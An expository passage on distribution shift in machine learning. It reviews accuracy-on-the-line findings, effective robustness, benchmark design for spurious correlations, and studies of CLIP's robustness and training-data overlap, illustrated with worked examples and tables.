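Training methods that use environments seldom beat ERM on new domains, so a developer might do just as well by choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy. This works only if models that do better in distribution also do better under shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. For each shift, they trained many models on the same distribution, tested each on held-out ID data and on the shifted data, and plotted the two results against each other.

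They rescaled both axes with the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%. On this scale, the models lay close to a straight line for many shifts. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD performance that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

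| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
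| iWildCam | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Performance usually fell under shift, but by a predictable amount. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line relating accuracy on ordinary data to accuracy under shift. Miller (2022) reports a similar pattern for text in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages did worse on passages from other sources, but often kept their ranking. Miller concludes that sensitivity to shift is probably a property of the datasets and that new training methods alone are unlikely to remove it.

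### Effective robustness

If ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy this well, a new method can raise OOD accuracy simply by raising ID accuracy. Effective robustness measures what remains after accounting for that. The evaluator fits a line with intercept $a$ and slope $b$ to a set of reference models, usually ones trained only on ID data, and subtracts the predicted OOD accuracy from the actual one:

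$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\big(a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))\big)$$

Suppose the line passes through a model with 80% ID and 60% OOD accuracy and another with 95% and 80%. Then $b$ is about 0.73 and $a$ about −0.36. Two new models score as follows:

| Model | ID | OOD | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 76% | 72% | +4 points |
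| B | 95% | 78% | 80% | −2 points |

Model B is the better choice for the shifted data because its OOD accuracy is higher. But model A is more interesting to a researcher, because something other than its ID accuracy makes it robust. Applying model A's technique to a stronger model might give better results than either.

Pretraining does not always increase effective robustness. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were more accurate on both ID and OOD data than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, both groups fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy, but on iWildCam the pretrained networks followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network recognize animals from many angles. This would help with new cameras but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above.

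### Why a line appears, and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the input be a vector of $d$ features with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$. For a linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1,

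$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With a slope of 0.7, an ID accuracy of 90% becomes 81.5% under shift, and one of 99% becomes 94.8%. The second term differs between classifiers but is small when there are many features, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction.

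This argument requires $\Delta$ to be unrelated to the classifiers, and a change in a spurious correlation violates that condition. If all the classifiers rely to some extent on grass to recognize cows, and the shift moves the cows onto sand, then $\Delta$ points against a direction the classifiers share, and those that rely most on grass lose the most accuracy. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who knows the models when choosing the shift.

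They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor linear fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images themselves, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as a version of their theory predicts. Effective robustness means little where the fit is poor, because the line then barely predicts OOD accuracy.

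### Models that gain in distribution and lose under shift

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training. They kept each network's features and retrained its final classifier with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 ERM models. When versions of the same network were compared, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy for nearly all of the ten networks, although the differences in ID accuracy were small.

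To cover a wider range, they also trained 24 classifiers at a time with a penalty for resembling each other. If $h$ is an image's feature vector and $\nabla_h g_i$ shows how classifier $i$'s output responds to changes in it, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h)$$

The penalty encourages the classifiers to rely on different features. Among these models, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy increased further. A study that includes many weak models can find a positive overall trend even though the trend reverses among the strong models a developer would choose from.

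Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how they selected their models. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Network 1: ID | Network 1: OOD | Network 2: ID | Network 2: OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 94% | 80% | 94% | 70% |
| Stopped later | 95% | 78% | 95% | 68% |
| Fully trained | 96% | 75% | 96% | 65% |

Each network loses OOD accuracy as it gains ID accuracy. If a researcher keeps only the version of each with the highest ID accuracy, the two remaining models both have 96% ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, and the trade-off is no longer visible. Teney and colleagues reproduced this effect with their own data. When they kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line instead of several downward-sloping ones.

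They also found inverse relations between ID and OOD accuracy, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, this time using standard training methods and results from every epoch. On Waterbirds and on the *Wild-Time* task of predicting a preprint's research field, the epoch with the best ID accuracy did not have the best OOD accuracy. Comparisons that choose models by ID accuracy, as DomainBed does in one of its three procedures, can therefore miss the models that do best under shift.

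The cause on Camelyon17 is less clear. Its ID test patches come from the same slides as the training patches, so a classifier can raise its ID accuracy by learning features specific to those slides. Testing on new slides from the training hospitals would show whether improving accuracy at those hospitals lowers accuracy at new ones.

### Tables of census and hospital records

Photographs usually contain enough information to determine the label, but tabular records often do not. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have different incomes because they live in places with different wages. $P(Y|X)$ can therefore change when a model is used in a new place.

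Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested whether the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under shift holds under such changes. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets. They trained 22 methods with 200 settings each and used the decomposition from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* to separate the drop in performance due to changes in the inputs from the drop due to changes in $P(Y|X)$.

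| Task | Shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to $P(Y \mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
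| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The line fits best in the last two rows, where most of the drop comes from the inputs. But among the other five shifts, the fit does not get worse as the share of the drop due to $P(Y|X)$ grows. The taxi data have the largest share of the five and the best fit. The evidence for Liu and colleagues' explanation therefore comes mainly from two shifts, one of which they constructed by sampling mostly younger people for training and mostly older people for testing.

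$R^2$ also depends on how much the models' ID accuracies vary. Suppose OOD accuracy is always 10 points below ID accuracy, apart from random deviations of about 2 points. If the ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, $R^2$ is 0.98. If their standard deviation is 2 points, $R^2$ is only 0.5, although the line's predictions are equally accurate in both cases. Miller and colleagues included very weak models, such as networks trained on 1% of CIFAR-10, which tends to raise $R^2$. Reporting the typical distance from the line in percentage points would make the two studies easier to compare.

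Changes in $P(Y|X)$ were common in the data. Accuracy dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of places or times, and in 87% of these pairs, changes in $P(Y|X)$ accounted for over half of the drop (the introduction gives 80%). But Liu and colleagues found little sign of such changes in the older tabular benchmarks they examined, which split people by sex and race. They measured this by relative regret, the percentage by which a model's error on the new group exceeds the lowest error achieved by a model trained for that group. An error of 30% where 20% is possible gives a relative regret of 50%. Regret was small on these benchmarks, so a model trained on the largest group was nearly as good for the smallest group as one trained for it.

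*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) seems to contradict this, since it reports a linear trend for tabular data. The study compared 19 methods on 15 yes/no prediction tasks, each with its own shift, such as a new region, type of insurance or school. The drop in accuracy for a well-tuned baseline ranged from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points for predicting whether a pupil at a new school will answer the next question correctly. Across all tasks and methods, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.81.

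Liu and colleagues fit a separate line for each shift, while Gardner and colleagues pool all 15 tasks, so the two findings address different questions. A pooled trend can arise simply because some tasks are easier than others, both in and out of distribution. If every method scores about 95% ID and 90% OOD on one task, and about 70% ID and 65% OOD on another, the pooled correlation will be high even if, within each task, the methods with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy. A developer therefore cannot use the pooled trend to choose a model for a given task.

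In TableShift, ID accuracy and the change in label frequencies together accounted for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. A change in label frequencies can lower overall accuracy even if a model's accuracy on each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of healthy patients and 60% of sick ones. Its accuracy is 91.5% if 10% of patients are sick and 81% if 40% are. However, the change in label frequencies is the same for every method on a given task, and there are only 15 tasks, so its apparent effect may partly reflect other differences between tasks. Gardner and colleagues found that methods designed for label shift did not reduce the drop from ID to OOD accuracy. Some methods designed for robustness did, but they had lower ID accuracy, and none consistently beat the baselines.

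### When a benchmark rewards ignoring the background

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if accuracy under shift rises linearly with ordinary accuracy across models, the benchmark does not test reliance on spurious features. They therefore do not take such a line on an image benchmark as evidence that ordinary progress also brings robustness.

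Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, state a condition for a useful test: under shift, the spurious correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak. A calculation shows why some weakening is not enough. Suppose an animal's shape has mean $y$ and its background has mean $my$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and both features have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier adds the shape to $w$ times the background and predicts the label from the sign of the result. Its accuracy is

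$$\text{acc} = \Phi\left(\frac{1 + wm}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right)$$

In training, $m = 1$. The table shows three classifiers under three possible shifts.

| Weight on background, $w$ | ID ($m = 1$) | Weaker ($m = 0.5$) | Uninformative ($m = 0$) | Reversed ($m = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

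When the shift only weakens the background as evidence, both classifiers that use the background still do better than the one that ignores it. A training method that made a classifier ignore the background would therefore score worse on a benchmark with this shift. The classifier that ignores the background comes first only in the last two columns, where the ranking is the reverse of the ID ranking.

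Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with lung X-rays. Many images of collapsed lungs also show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. If most patients with a collapsed lung at the test hospital also have tubes, the model will score well there. The error appears only with untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

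Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. In most of them they found accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on ordinary data also had higher accuracy under shift. On this view, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that ERM matches specialized methods is little evidence about spurious correlations, because a model can rely on them and still score well on most of the test sets. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend benchmarks without this pattern and advise against averaging results over datasets. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that abruptly change a correlation.

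Defenders of the existing benchmarks can reply that models do face new cameras and later years in use, whether or not these shifts reverse a correlation. If most real shifts leave the correlations partly intact, using the background is sensible and ERM is the right choice. *Understanding Domain Generalization* gives this reply some support. In its synthetic experiments, specialized methods handled spurious correlations and wrong labels better than ERM, but they did not reliably beat ERM on real benchmarks. The paper conjectures that ERM's failure under spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice. But Salaudeen and colleagues would expect the same result from benchmarks that don't test for this failure, so the result can't show which side is right.

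If a well-designed test for spurious features never shows a line, then a line is evidence against a benchmark. The absence of a line is still not evidence for the benchmark, because changes in $P(Y|X)$ and random noise in the images can also break the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many nuisance features, can even make the relation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. It also proves a lower bound on the OOD error for a linear classifier.

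This probably happens because a model can fit a wrong label only by giving weight to features unrelated to the true label. Suppose a model puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 independent nuisance features with a standard deviation of 1. In distribution, their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If a shift raises every one of these features by 1, the sum rises by 10, which could outweigh the features that do predict the label. Longer training can improve ID accuracy while also fitting more of the wrong labels, so OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises.

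A model can also stay near the line while getting worse on part of the test set. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on four fifths of the shifted images and lowers it from 70% to 60% on the rest. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, so the model stays near the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for such subsets with a method called OODSelect. In some benchmarks, higher ID accuracy predicted lower OOD accuracy on subsets containing more than half of the OOD images. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

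Searching for a subset creates a selection problem like that of ImageNet-A. If two models make different errors, one can always pick the images that only the weaker model classifies correctly. A subset is convincing if the inverse relation also holds for models that were not used in the search, and if the images share something a person can recognize, as the X-rays do.

### New styles and changed correlations

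The right choice of training method seems to depend on whether a shift brings new kinds of input and whether it changes the correlations among familiar ones. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the first diversity shift and the second correlation shift. Its examples of diversity shift are PACS, whose domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS, which combines four photo collections. Its example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, in which the colour of a digit is a misleading cue.

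Recent results fit this division only loosely. The table compares ERM with IRM. Office-Home, which has images in four styles, also belongs with the diversity shifts.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | New styles | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| PACS, pretrained features unchanged | New styles | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| VLCS, pretrained features unchanged | New photo collection | 74.3% | 74.5% |
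| Office-Home, pretrained features unchanged | New styles | 56.5% | 56.1% |
| Colored MNIST, 500 training images | Changed correlation | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Colored MNIST, 2,000 training images | Changed correlation | 90.0% | 91.0% |

The first row comes from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). CORAL did no better than ERM there (83.5%), while Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across domains, reached 85.5%. GMoE reached 87.3%, but it uses a different network architecture, so its lead may have little to do with how it handles domains.

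The next three rows come from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which freezes the pretrained network so that differences between methods come from their objectives. But if the frozen features barely distinguish one sketch from another, training with either objective can't improve them. This may be why both methods were only 37.6% accurate on the sketches in PACS.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM leads by a point or more only on the coloured digits. Its lead there shrinks from 3 points to 1 as the training set grows, and with five runs per method, the 1-point lead is only about 1.5 standard errors. More data helped much more than the choice of method. With 500 images, ERM scored 13 points below a reference model given the digits without colour, which scored 82%. With 2,000 images, ERM was 3 points below the reference model's 93%.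 According to the paper, methods that use groups should help most when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does here and the background does in Waterbirds.

Accuracy under shift depends on the training domains as well as the method. In the usual version of Colored MNIST, colour correlates positively with the label in two domains and negatively in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well on the first two domains but badly on the third. Adding a training domain where the correlation was positive but somewhat weaker did not solve the problem, whereas adding one where it was negative made accuracy much more even across domains. Tests of whether a method can discover that colour is unreliable therefore need to report how colour correlates with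 the label in each training domain.

Methods that make the inputs of different domains look alike can make predictions worse when correlations change. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested several on three benchmarks with spurious correlations and few unlabelled images from the new domain. Most improved little on ERM, and some did worse. If most training images show cows on grass and most new images show camels on grass, matching the two sets of features can align the camels with the cows.

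The two kinds of shift call for different test designs. *NICO++* (2023) argues that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and little concept shift, while Salaudeen and colleagues want one in which a correlation reverses. A benchmark can meet both demands because, as with the cow on the beach, the background's relation to the label can change while the whole photograph's relation to it stays the same.

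These comparisons don't isolate the kind of shift, because PACS and Colored MNIST also differ in their images, labels and number of classes. A cleaner experiment would train each method once on red and green digits, then test it on blue digits and on digits with the colours reversed. The first test set would introduce a new colour and the second would change the correlation between colour and label, with the same shapes and labels in both.

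## Are these tests still out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data?

A criterion marks images as unusual relative to a particular training set. Sketches are new to a model trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, but not to one trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of which are drawings, cartoons or photographs of things in odd places. Evaluators often don't know what such large training sets contain, as with the large language models tested on BOSS. Yu and colleagues note that ObjectNet and the variants of ImageNet have no training data of their own. Evaluators usually use them to test models trained on ImageNet, the only models for which these test sets are clearly out of distribution.

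### CLIP and its surprising robustness

ORIC chooses absent objects using image and sentence vectors from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with those of sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, without training on labelled examples.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco et al., 2022) reports that most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP also loses much less on many other variants, so its effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts) is high. But this comparison treats ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy for every model. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so both test sets are shifted for it, and a small difference between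 its accuracies on them does not necessarily mean that the shift did little harm.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of the robustness:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier studies that trained on random subsets | Lower accuracy, but the same effective robustness |
| Captions during training | CLIP and an ordinary classifier, both trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet images | Both roughly followed the same line |
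| Wording of the sentences at test time | More than 100 experiments with different wordings | No more gain than from mixing in random guesses |
| CLIP's type of loss | Networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses | Little or no effective robustness |
| Training distribution | Models trained on 15 million images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site | More robust than ImageNet models, with or without full captions |

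The experiment on captions is weaker than it looks. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet images was only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet and 2.7% accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches. With accuracy this low, a difference in robustness would be hard to detect.

The Flickr experiment is more convincing. Fang and colleagues had one model learn features from the images alone, then trained it on labels they found by searching the titles and descriptions for class names. The search labeled only 11% of the images. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Full captions therefore seem unnecessary for robustness.

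This leaves the training distribution as the remaining explanation, but doesn't show which property of it matters. Varied training images might teach a model features that also work on unfamiliar images, or the training data might contain images like those in the tests.

### Removing the closest matches

OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so researchers train their own versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on LAION-400M was 35% accurate on the sketches least similar to its training images and up to 69% accurate on duplicated ones. This difference alone doesn't show that the duplicates helped,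 because some objects may be both easier to recognize and more common on the web.

They therefore removed the closest matches and trained new models. Let $s(t,x)$ be the cosine similarity of CLIP's vectors for a test image $t$ and a training image $x$. For every test image $t$, they removed each web image $x$ with

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

where $z$ ranges over ImageNet's training images. Afterwards, no test image had a closer match among the web images than in ImageNet. They started from about 200 million LAION images without duplicates and added ImageNet's training images. The table shows accuracy in percent. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

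| Images removed to match | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| All six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

A model trained only on ImageNet that scores 68% there would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the closest matches reduced it by only about 5, so near-copies are not the main cause of the advantage.

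A model trained on the remaining data can still be familiar with sketches in general. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the rule removes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and many less similar sketches of dogs. The researchers acknowledged this and explained that removing all sketches would require a classifier that can tell sketches from photographs almost perfectly.

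### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Photographs with fine texture count as natural, and drawings or paintings with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. They then set the classifier's thresholds so that 98% of its assignments to either style were correct on validation data.

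At this strict setting, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. After the 2023 experiment removed matches to all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions. By these figures, the experiment removed only about a quarter of the clearly identifiable renditions.

The classifier found about 57 million natural images, which became LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on these cleaned tests.

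| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. The difference was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Adding renditions while keeping the total at 57 million raised accuracy to about 40%, so neither the size of the training set nor the loss of ambiguous images can explain the gap. The 17.8% accuracy without renditions may overstate generalization, because at 98% precision about a million images in LAION-Natural might not be natural.

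This is compatible with the 2023 result, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues present it as a direct challenge. Other images in the same style as the test images matter a lot, even though near-copies of the test images matter little. Training on more natural images also helped somewhat, reducing the number of renditions models needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Exposure to drawings does not explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs. On these sets, the model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. LAION may contain photographs with viewpoints and backgrounds similar to those in these test sets, but testing this would require a classifier for those properties, which are harder to define than a sketch.

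### Animals on backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Wang, Lin and Chen (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, designed the CounterAnimal test for CLIP instead of ImageNet models. It divides natural photographs of animals into a common group, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter group with plausible but less usual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. Their project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, reports that CLIP models trained on either OpenAI's data or LAION perform notably worse on the counter group, and that ImageNet models are more robust.

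*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) gives scores for a mid-sized CLIP model and also tests it on parts of each image:

| What CLIP receives | Common group | Counter group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 83.5% | 68.0% | 15.5 points |
| Animal only | 81.6% | 68.4% | 13.2 |
| Background only | 70.2% | 53.0% | 17.2 |

Removing the backgrounds closed only about 2 points of the 15.5-point gap, which suggests that misleading backgrounds are not its main cause. The animals in the counter group may be smaller, partly hidden or in unusual postures. CLIP also identified more than half of the counter group from the background alone, so either these backgrounds are still informative or the outline of the missing animal reveals what it is. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause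 of the gaps for the models it examined.

The way the groups were chosen can also create a gap by chance. *Spurious Features Robustness* (2025), a set of reading notes on the dataset, describes the easy group as common backgrounds on which CLIP is correct and the hard group as rarer ones on which it is likely to fail. Suppose CLIP is 75% accurate on an animal regardless of background, and there are 50 photographs for each of ten backgrounds. The measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best and worst backgrounds will typically differ by about 19 points.

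CLIP models with different training data all do worse on the counter group, which is unlikely to be chance unless they share most of their errors on individual photographs. But the comparison with ImageNet models is still unfair, for the same reason that ImageNet-A is unfair to the networks used to filter it. A set built from the errors of ImageNet models might favour CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, using a test that includes 50 known artefacts of a particular dataset. CLIP did much worse than the linear classifiers when class names were ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and when images contained text. Testing both kinds of model on two sets, one built from each kind's errors, would show how much the selection matters.

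Pasted images provide better evidence that backgrounds affect CLIP, because the same birds can appear on each background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on water birds was 88.3% over water and 70.1% over land. On land birds, it was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. CLIP must have learned to associate birds with backgrounds from web images, because it was not trained on the Waterbirds training set. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) extends this design by placing objects from 33 classes, from black swans to dishwashers, on the same set of backgrounds, which lets an evaluator separate the effect of the background from the difficulty of the object.

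### Distortions that are rare on the web

Other designers try to make images unlike anything on the web. ImageNet-C, an older benchmark, adds distortions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs, but web collections already contain many blurred and noisy images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six artificial distortions, each at five intensities. One builds the picture from small photographs used as tiles, and another redraws it with bent vertical lines. The benchmark applies the distortions to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, which gives about 131,000 test images.

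The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. A search of LAION easily turned up images that resemble ImageNet-C's distortions. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of two sets of image features, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

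The lower scores are weak evidence that the tests are unfamiliar to the models, because a familiar test can still be hard. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that challenged existing models, and set the highest intensities so that either people or a reference model could only guess. In a more informative experiment, they took a large vision transformer trained on web images and ImageNet and fine-tuned it on other photographs with the same distortions.

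| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Overlaid image patches ("stickers") | 24.6% | 67.4% |

This comparison is like the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS. Before the extra training, the model's average accuracy on distorted images was 57%, about 43 points below its 99.8% on undistorted ones. Training on the distortions recovered about 30 of those points, which suggests that much of the drop came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information. The checkerboard is a mild shift by this measure, since the model was already 88% accurate on it.

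Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models were about as accurate as the best people on three distortions and much more accurate on the other three, although people did best on the strongest vertical lines. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected input. This may be compatible with the poor results on renditions after training only on natural images, because a distorted photograph still contains parts of the original, such as patches of fur or background between the stickers, while a line drawing has none.

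GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, were the newest general-purpose models in the comparison, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Like HANS, LAION-C is public, so developers might train on it, although Li and colleagues ask them to do so only for analysis.

### Describing a shift in words

Names such as "Sketch" and "LAION-C" tell an evaluator little about how a dataset differs from the training data. In July 2026, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, proposed a way to have CLIP generate a description. If $v$ is CLIP's vector for an image and $t_j$ its vector for an attribute such as "striped", the attribute's score is $s_j = 100\cos(v, t_j)$. Averaging the scores over all images in a dataset gives a profile, and subtracting ImageNet's profile from that of a variant shows which attributes became more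 or less present:

$$\Delta_j = \bar{s}_j^{\,\text{variant}} - \bar{s}_j^{\,\text{ImageNet}}$$

For ImageNet-Sketch, the attributes that rose most included "colorless", "gray", "cartoon" and "digital", while colour attributes fell. For ImageNet-R, they included "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed", which matches its designers' description of the dataset. The method doesn't need image labels.

The descriptions can also improve CLIP's predictions. Gare and colleagues added the five attributes that rose most to the sentences CLIP compares with each image, changing "a photo of a dog" to "a cartoon photo of a dog", for example. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 35.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 56.2% to 59.3% on ImageNet-R.

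An evaluator could use the attributes as candidates for an auxiliary variable, for example by testing colourless and coloured images separately. But a profile also changes with the mix of classes. ImageNet-R has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so an attribute typical of those classes would rise even if the style stayed the same. Comparing profiles over the same classes would avoid this. The method can also describe a shift only in words that CLIP connects with images. It can identify cartoons because CLIP learned what they look like, but it would probably struggle with a distortion CLIP had never encountered.

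### New to the model or unusual in the world

"Out of distribution" can mean that an image is new to the model or that it is unusual in the world. For a model trained on a small, ordinary dataset, the two often coincide. For a model trained on web data, they come apart:

| Test | New to the model | Unusual in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches, for a model trained on LAION | No | No |
| Sketches, for a model trained on LAION-Natural | Mostly | No |
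| LAION-C | Probably | Yes, but artificial |
| Animals on rare backgrounds | Usually unknown | Yes |
| Text from after the training period | Yes | Often not |

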